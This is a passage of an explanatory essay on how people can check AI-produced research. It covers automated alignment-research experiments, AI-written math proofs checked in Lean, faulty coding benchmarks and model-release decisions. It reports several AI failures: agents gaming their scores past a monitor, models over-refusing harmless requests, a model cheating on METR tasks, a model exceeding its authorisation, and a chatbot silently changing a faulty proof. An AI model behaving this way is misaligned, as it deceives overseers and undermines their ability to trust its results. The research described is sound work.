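None of these experiments had judges decide which policy a government should adopt, what people ought to value, or whether a body of research supports its conclusion. Some used questions that were relevant to policy, such as whether a cloth mask filters less than a surgical one. A laboratory can answer that, but it can't settle whether to have a rule about masks. Carro and colleagues mention an earlier debate study that used subjective questions. Such a study can show what sways judges, but not how accurate they are.

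One design for harder questions uses experts in place of an answer key. Non-experts judge the AI's work with some form of help, and experts then check their judgments. Researchers call this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of the two groups. In an early version from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered exam questions better than the model alone or people without it.

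Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed those data and found a simpler explanation for part of the result. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may just have answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer to everything else. Suppose a person knows half the answers and the model is right 70% of the time on both halves. Together they score 85%, even though the person caught no mistakes by judging the model's reasoning. This advantage disappears as models come to know everything the person knows.

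The same design, with a panel of economists as the experts, could test whether councillors can judge an AI's analysis of a congestion charge. It would work for the parts on which economists agree for good reasons. It can't test the tasks that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, because experts make systematic mistakes on them. Leike described the same limit in his 2023 talk, and said he didn't know whether anyone has a good system for working out what good economic policy is.

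Leike preferred a design in which researchers take a real question and an AI's answer to it, then make a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw. Each judge sees only one version, with or without help, and has to find the flaw if there is one. This requires no complete answer key, because researchers only need to know that the altered answer is worse than the original, not whether the original was correct. Leike described an experiment with summaries in which people who saw critiques by an AI found more of the flaws.

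This could work for policy advice too. Researchers could alter a report on the congestion charge so that it counts the same benefit twice, and see who notices. A listener at the talk pointed out that judges or their AI assistants might learn to recognise altered text. This design, like Carlsmith's planted mistakes, would also leave other kinds of error untested.

For research judgement, the closest proposal is Carlsmith's suggestion to keep recent results out of an AI's training data. An easier version would use studies that scientists finished after the training data ends, so that the model can't have read the outcome. Two AIs could argue about whether a planned experiment will work, a scientist from another field could decide between them, and the published result would show whether the scientist chose correctly. None of the experiments described here did this. This design would test research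 judgement on real cases, but only on questions that an experiment soon settles, and the published result might be wrong.

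## Experiments in which AI agents do alignment research

For some alignment problems, a computer can calculate how well a method works, so nobody has to judge whether the research looks convincing. In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, researchers gave such problems to AI agents, which chose methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and read one another's results. After each attempt, the agents received a score and tried to beat it. Carlsmith calls this kind of research "number go up".

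### A weak teacher and a strong student

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a small version of the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors. A weak model stands in for people, and a strong model for the AI they can't easily judge. The weak model labels examples, for instance by choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and some of its labels are wrong. The strong model learns from these labels, and if it only copies them, it will repeat the mistakes. The researchers wanted a training method that would let the strong model do as well as if all the labels had been correct. Jan Leike, who proposed automating alignment research in 2022, is one of the five authors.

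They scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct labels. If a method gets the student to 65% using only the teacher's labels, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, or 0.25.

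Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. With the invented accuracies above, the human result would be 64.6% and the agents' result 79.4%.

This comparison favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the two people were adjusting existing ones, and because they could have their work scored as often as they liked. Once test results guide the next attempt, they no longer show how well a method does on new examples, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set had essentially become part of the search. The agents also found several ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated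 Alignment Researchers* (2026), states that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

Tests on other problems are better evidence. The researchers applied the two leading methods from the chatbot data to judging solutions in mathematics and code. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in code, which was still about twice the human result. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics but reduced performance in code. It relied heavily on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

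The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the way they drew out the model's preferences was too simple. According to the technical report, this method had scored 0.78, so the trial didn't test the one that reached 0.97. Anthropic's summary nevertheless calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. A single trial of one method is weak evidence, but it fits the mixed results on code. The agents' methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on, which other models and data may lack.

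### Ten failures with public benchmarks

In a second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried harder to rule out narrow fixes. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks already measure, so a benchmark decides whether a fix works. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning about hard-to-supervise tasks as a reason for this choice.

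For each failure, the researchers picked a small open model with plenty of room to improve, at the scale of two to seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Four agents first surveyed the published methods. Then five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel, each repeating the same steps:

1. The agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, and chooses a method.
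2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has seen any result.
3. A monitor, also built on Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The method trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for all five agents.

The search lasted up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

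The agents tried to improve results on three to five benchmarks at once. The score on each benchmark is the percentage of the gap between the model's result before training and a perfect result that the method closes. For example, if a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 85% afterwards, the method has closed 45 of the 60 missing points and scores 75%.

The researchers combined the benchmarks using the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. Suppose a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on the third. The ordinary average is 60%, but the geometric mean is zero. If the method closed 10% of the gap on the third benchmark, the ordinary average would rise only to 63%, but the geometric mean would rise to 43%. An agent therefore gains nothing by improving some benchmarks if it makes no progress on another.

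The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it reads | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request because of how someone has disguised it | 67% |
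| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group influence what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
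| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The percentages come from different models and benchmarks, so they don't show which failures are easiest to fix in general.

For each failure, the researchers also kept back one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks. For each failure, the researchers then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it in two more ways. They applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted. They also audited the trained models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents new situations, talks to the model, and tries to bring out the bad behaviour. Another AI rates the worst thing the model does on a scale from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length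 of conversation. The audit is the most convincing of the tests because nobody had used it to choose the methods.

The study's appendix shows that scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases where the agents fixed a failure, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic had reported that the agents found all ten fixes "without degrading capabilities". The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but these methods passed because the tests were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. A single drop of this size might be chance, but ten drops across five models are hard to explain that way. Chen and colleagues say that the check can rule out a collapse but can't certify that nothing was lost.

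### How the agents compared with researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team turned each idea into code and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

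The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and passed it after 6.4 hours of searching on average. With five agents, that is 32 agent-hours, or about $130 at the study's figure of about $4 per agent-hour. This is less than the $150 the study paid a researcher for one hour. The $4 doesn't include the cost of the chips that trained the models.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could revise their ideas after seeing a score and the researchers couldn't. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high by luck. The hidden benchmarks and audits reduce this problem, because a method that scored well on the first tests only by luck won't tend to do so again on new ones.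 The human ideas didn't go through those further tests, so the size of the agents' lead remains uncertain.

The geometric mean added to the researchers' disadvantage. An idea that greatly improves results on two benchmarks but slightly worsens them on a third scores zero, and its author never learns that a small change might have fixed it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero, though some might have scored respectably after one revision.

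Anthropic's summary makes the agents' lead over human researchers look larger than it was. It reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%, but the 85% averages only the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% averages all six human ideas. In the main run, the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap. According to the summary, this was 20% better than the best human idea, which must therefore have closed about 68%. The two methods were also similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

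In the April study, agents that each began with a different vague suggestion did much better than agents without one, which soon settled on similar ideas. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded in *Import AI 454* (2026) that proposing research directions was "the only meaningful role a human played". In August, Chen and colleagues tested whether people could help by telling the agents where to start. They gave 30 runs a researcher's idea and let 30 others choose for themselves, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. They explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods.

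Even the agents that weren't given a human idea had human help, because they had all read a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. Clark's remark also leaves out that people chose the problem, built the datasets and tried to remove shortcuts from them. The August result gives people less reason to suggest directions to agents, but it doesn't affect the other jobs, which determine whether a high score means anything.

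### When a higher score didn't mean safer behaviour

Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of benchmarks matters by having a team of agents improve performance on only one prompt injection benchmark. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% on one related benchmark and made the model worse on a second (−12%). But it appeared to close about 69% on a further benchmark the agents hadn't seen, so aiming at one test doesn't always produce a narrow fix.

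The results for jailbreaks were more consistent. Three teams each worked on a different benchmark, and each raised the score on its own benchmark. When the researchers tried the three winning methods on benchmarks those teams hadn't worked on, the average change was no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. On two of the three target benchmarks, the methods with the largest gains also made the model refuse harmless requests. In the most extreme case, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% minimum the researchers had set.

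Using several benchmarks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different points in the ranking. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The difference between the two methods is within the margin of error, so the winner showed no measurable gain in honesty over the middle method. On prompt injection, the middle method reduced the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner reduced it slightly further, to 2.1.

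Chen and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. The benchmarks may stop being informative once a method does fairly well on them, the small models may already be about as safe as they can get with so little training, or the gains may continue too slowly to show up. They audited only four methods for each failure, which is too few to tell these explanations apart. The first would be the most worrying, because agents could then keep improving benchmark scores long after the models stopped getting safer.

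In another pair of runs, the agents could train only methods that an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, this restriction raised the best benchmark score from 23% to 34%, but in the audit the new method did worse than the old one and barely better than no training. On power seeking, both methods scored 41% on the benchmark, but the new one was far safer in the audit. The researchers did only one run for each failure, so luck may explain part of these results. Even so, anyone choosing by benchmark score would have picked the worse method on sycophancy and had no reason to prefer either one on power seeking.

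Agents can also end up optimising for the audit itself. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week training a model with 32 billion parameters, trying to improve ten kinds of behaviour together, with Petri audits as their score. The best method that the researchers accepted scored 21.6 on a scale where 100 would mean closing every gap. They rejected another method that scored 48.0, and every method that scored between these two, because the resulting models refused harmless requests more often than before.

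The check worked because the researchers had expected this shortcut and could measure it. Refusing more often is an obvious way for a model to look safe. They also checked whether a model had stopped writing coherently, learned to recognise an audit, or replaced one kind of misbehaviour with another. No check would have caught a shortcut they hadn't anticipated, and a method using one might have won.

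Some of the agents also tried to get around the rules on purpose. A second monitor found attempts to game the score in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), none of which produced a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because the current model tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning, but doesn't assume that future models will do the same. The monitor was again Opus 4.8, so it may share the agents' blind spots.

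### Training a more capable model

In most of the August experiments, a strong AI improved a much weaker one, but developers who automate alignment research would eventually need an AI to help align its more capable successor. To try this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an audit of ten failures, while the released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

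This is impressive for so little data, but it doesn't mean that 2,400 examples could replace most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5's task was to improve this audit score, and the researchers used the same kind of audit to compare the models. The released model's training also had to cover behaviour that the audit doesn't measure, and Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole. The two models were also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of AI capabilities, so the experiment is only weak evidence about what would happen with a far more capable successor.

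### Choosing what to measure

The experiments are good evidence that agents can take over much of the search for a method once people have built a good proxy. But the experiments can't show whether the proxies capture the failures that matter most. Researchers already knew about all ten failures in the August study and could measure them. Chen and colleagues point out that dangerous behaviour may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, and that some of it may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They didn't test whether their fixes last through extensive further training of other kinds, which a real model might go through before release.

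The researchers describe their task as comparatively safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. But fallible people chose the benchmarks. Before accepting one, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 of a model's answers, and judged whether it brought out the behaviour they wanted to measure. Some benchmarks also rely on an AI to grade the answers. Carefully judging a few dozen benchmarks is still much less work than judging 1,601 methods, but a mistake about a benchmark affects every method that agents develop with it.

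Both teams expect people's work to shift in this direction. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations. They also say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. That supports Christiano's view that checking is easier than producing, at least for methods whose results a computer had already measured. Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are much harder to verify if developers reward only the score.

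Anthropic hopes that progress on the weak-teacher problem could eventually help with research that is harder to check. If a strong model can learn well from a weak teacher, people might be able to train it to evaluate research that they judge badly themselves. But calculating the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which the researchers had for chatbot replies, mathematics and code. As in the experiments with human judges, success on questions with an answer key may not carry over to questions without one. One of the two leading methods had already failed when the researchers moved it from chatbot replies to code.

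Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict failures that have no benchmark yet. It would learn from how developers trained one generation of models and what went wrong with it, then forecast new problems in the next generation. People could measure how often the forecasts came true by testing the model on past generations, whose failures are already on record. However, those records contain only the failures that somebody noticed, so the model would have no examples of failures that stayed hidden.

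## Cases from real use: mathematics, code, science and safety decisions

When people ask an AI a real question, they have no answer key, but they can still check part of some answers mechanically. In mathematics that part can be very large. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, produced largely by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related problems. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

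Some of these results came with a formal proof that Lean had accepted, and the rest came with only a written argument. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says only that "many of the proofs" had been checked in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share at 42%.

### Proofs that Lean had accepted

One of the manuscripts claims to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. If the conjecture is true, then for many optimisation problems no fast method can get noticeably closer to the best solution than existing methods do. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) reported that his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the manuscript read like the work of someone on psychedelics and mentioned a lot of earlier research without explaining its use.

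As far as Aaronson could tell, almost nobody had yet understood any of the new proofs. He was still fairly sure that this one was a proof, because Lean had accepted a formal version. People therefore had good grounds to believe a theorem whose proof they couldn't follow, as promised in the early proposals for a proof-only oracle.

They still had to know which theorem Lean had checked. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is manageable for a famous conjecture, because experts know exactly how it should be stated and can compare the definitions line by line. But somebody has to do it for each result, and only a handful of people may be able to do it for an obscure problem.

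The Lean proof may also differ from the argument in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrated this with a small example. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, together with a faulty proof. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it silently replaced the factors with the correct ones, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted the result, although the supplied proof was wrong.

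They found similar mismatches in a more important proof, which OpenAI had announced in September as a solution to a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its conclusion is that a flow can start out smooth and still break down after a finite time. One step in the written version limits how fast a certain function and its first *m* derivatives can vary, using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5, so it establishes less. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it are different.

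Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the mismatch casts little doubt on the theorem. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn from the written proof or reuse a step from it. Anyone who uses the bound with *m* + 4 derivatives relies on a claim that Lean hasn't checked.

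The researchers told ChatGPT which step worried them, and in under four minutes it reported the mismatch and cited the relevant pages and lines of code. They could then compare the two and see that it was right. Bostrom and Christiano had hoped for this kind of help, though here people already suspected where the flaw was.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no procedure can translate every mathematical text faithfully, and that in general the task is harder than deciding whether a program halts. This limit applies to procedures that must handle every possible text, so a patient reader can still compare one manuscript with one Lean file.

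### Proofs that only people could check

In February, OpenAI submitted ordinary written proof attempts for ten research problems to a challenge called First Proof. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) noted that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review. The October release again contained many ordinary written proofs, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from the repository that some results without a formal proof "could have issues".

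The day after releasing its mathematics manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* recounts. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some of the claims. OpenAI's checks before publication had missed these problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's internal audit with finding them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

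The 17 manuscripts in which somebody had found something to fix almost at once are 2.4% of the total. That figure is a poor estimate of how many contain errors, because few people had read any of the manuscripts closely. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for frontier research. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expected some of the proofs without a Lean version to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell also expected more errors.

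Lean would not accept a proof that depended on the wrong sign. But an AI translating the manuscript might silently correct the sign, as the chatbot corrected the factors, and leave the error in the text. If the theorem were false, no correction to the proof would help, and the translation would fail. Formalising a result is therefore a good way to find out whether it is true, but a less reliable way to find mistakes in the written argument.

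Experts could check only a small part of the release quickly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his work in number theory, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He considered seven relevant, found only one with a formal proof, and said acceptance would take time. Townsend thought OpenAI should have announced the formally verified results first. That would have had little downside for readers and let them start with theorems they had good reason to believe.

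Many of the manuscripts were also very hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems and would have thrown it out as a journal editor. Hector Pasten of the Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

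Editors often treat bad writing as a sign of bad mathematics, which is usually reasonable with human authors. The Unique Games manuscript suggests that this may not work for AI-written papers, since its text was bewildering but Lean accepted the accompanying proof. Asking another AI doesn't settle whether a result is correct either. The mathematician in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results, and it called the result "a serious hallucination". Without a formal proof or an expert's verdict, a reader can't tell whether the manuscript or GPT-5.6 Sol was mistaken.

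### Whether the theorems were worth proving

A correct proof may be of little use if someone has already published the result. An OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing solutions in the literature. The website listed the problems as open only because the person who ran it didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful, but a proof checker couldn't have shown that the results had already been published.

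OpenAI's release of ten results in August 2026 drew a different objection. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the company helped formalise the proofs in Lean and takes responsibility for their correctness. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that mathematicians were still unhappy because they thought the release fell short of academic standards, and Lean cannot check whether a release meets those standards.

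Opinions on the value of the October results vary widely. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era in mathematics and mathematical physics. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that other researchers found nonsensical explanations and work that people had already done. Some argued that solutions nobody understands give mathematicians little to build on. Both views can be right about different manuscripts, or about the same manuscript at different times, since a good textbook chapter may explain a proof a few years after an October in which nobody understood it.

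Several mathematicians suspected that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with some of the questions, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do some of the work of choosing theorems, which weakens the complaint in Yudkowsky's dialogue that this is where the real work lies. People would still have to decide which of its choices were good, and Buzzard thought fewer than a quarter of those he looked at were good.

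Leech and colleagues point out that the model produced publishable results on about 9% of the problems it received, while an earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve. A Lean proof is equally good however many other problems the model failed to solve, but the failures would help readers judge the other manuscripts, because they would show how often the model writes a convincing argument that turns out to be wrong.

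OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October, which can be checked to very different degrees. One refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that one kind of logic puzzle takes exponentially longer to solve as it grows. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that the argument and a Lean proof are public. A group including two of the people who proposed the hypothesis is studying the result, and its members have stressed that taking part doesn't mean they certify it.

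Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory is mathematically sound, but outsiders can't examine the 1,147-page proof until a committee of five physicists is convinced that it is correct and releases it. A day before the announcement, an independent advisory group of mathematicians had recommended that companies not choose in advance who sees a result, because doing so gives unequal access and lets the company borrow the experts' reputation.

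### Code that passes its tests

Programmers mostly rely on tests instead of proofs. Moving a program from one language to another suits testing, because the old version shows what the new one should do. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, moved to Rust in July 2026. Tests on such a port can show that the two versions behave alike in every case they cover. Somebody still has to judge how likely the versions are to differ in other cases, and whether programmers will be able to maintain the new code.

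The tests can be wrong. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI models real problems from software projects and runs tests on their solutions. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, out of 500 in the benchmark. At least 59.4% of those 138 problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. In a second audit, OpenAI also found faulty tests in SWE-bench Pro.

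A model could therefore lose points for good work, and training it on such tests would teach it to avoid some correct answers. Because OpenAI audited problems that models often failed, it was likely to find tests that were too strict. It would seldom have sampled tests that accept bad code, because those make a problem look easy.

The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model can then pass by remembering a solution instead of solving the problem, and the test result is the same either way. In each of these cases, people had to notice that the results didn't mean what everybody had assumed.

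### Research papers that experts rejected

A computer can rerun the code and statistics in a machine learning paper, but readers have to judge whether the paper answers its question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but hadn't yet made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and additional money for computing. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

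One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data that differ from its training data. Both reviewers were confident in rejecting the agents' papers.

| Criterion | Personas | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
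| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents needed human help with only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran them. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Before the study, nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

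The reviewers objected to the reasoning. In the personas paper, the agent seemed to have picked its five main character traits by hand, gave little justification for its training data, and used a possibly circular measure. The reviewer thought it had made some of its choices after seeing the results. In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the code would not have revealed these problems, because the numbers were probably right.

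The agents started well, with ideas that resembled those in the original research, but dropped them after small tests that were too weak to be conclusive. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never resumed its search, although it had about 110 hours left. Both used less than half of their model budget.

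The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments, and these comments raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and claiming less. They gave too much weight to one lenient reviewing tool and treated the most serious criticisms as no more important than the minor ones. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that it may reject everything. Both papers were bad, so the experiment didn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.

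The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and were co-authors of the study. Some of its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Ordinary peer review would avoid some of these biases but isn't very consistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The specific faults the reviewers named are more persuasive than their scores, because the team released the agent's paper on personas and other people can look for the faults in it.

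Two papers are also too few to show how often agents would succeed. Before the study, colleagues' median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%. If that was right for each paper and the two outcomes were independent, both would fail 49% of the time. It would take nine rejections in a row to make a 30% success rate look implausible by the usual 5% standard. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with different software, showed most of the same weaknesses when the team gave it the question about tables, though it found and used real data where the first agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. This makes it less likely that the failures were peculiar to one model.

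Agents built on the same model had done better than the human ideas in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where a benchmark scored every attempt. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, an agent had to decide for itself what counted as a good answer. The tasks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the missing score caused the failures, but it fits the reviewers' complaints.

### Decisions about releasing a model

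Companies rely partly on measurements of a model's abilities when deciding whether to release it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

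Whether cheating counts as success can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model gets a passing score on six out of ten long tasks, but three of those passes come from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The model passes 60% of the tasks if cheating counts as success, which puts its horizon above the length of these tasks, but only 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its horizon below it.

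Neither rule is obviously right, because a run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the work honestly. METR didn't consider the figures robust. The scoring is mechanical, but people have to decide which runs involved cheating and how to treat them, and here that decision changed the result more than twentyfold.

An overall safety assessment takes even more judgement. One example is the alignment risk assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published with the model in September 2026. OpenAI published a text on safety cases the same month. Writing the argument out as a safety case makes it easier to see which steps rest on tests and which on somebody's opinion, but it doesn't make the opinions more accurate.

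A decision not to release a model can rest on much less evidence. In late September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not always stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the company judged that it wasn't reliable enough. A few clear failures can justify stopping a release, but passing the same tests would not have shown that the model was safe, because they covered only particular situations.

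OpenAI's decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't confirm it by watching what happens, because the world would look much the same whether the company prevented serious harm or was too cautious. A mistaken release is easier to recognise if it leads to an accident. But a year without one could mean either that the assessment was sound or that the model was never used in a situation where it would have failed.
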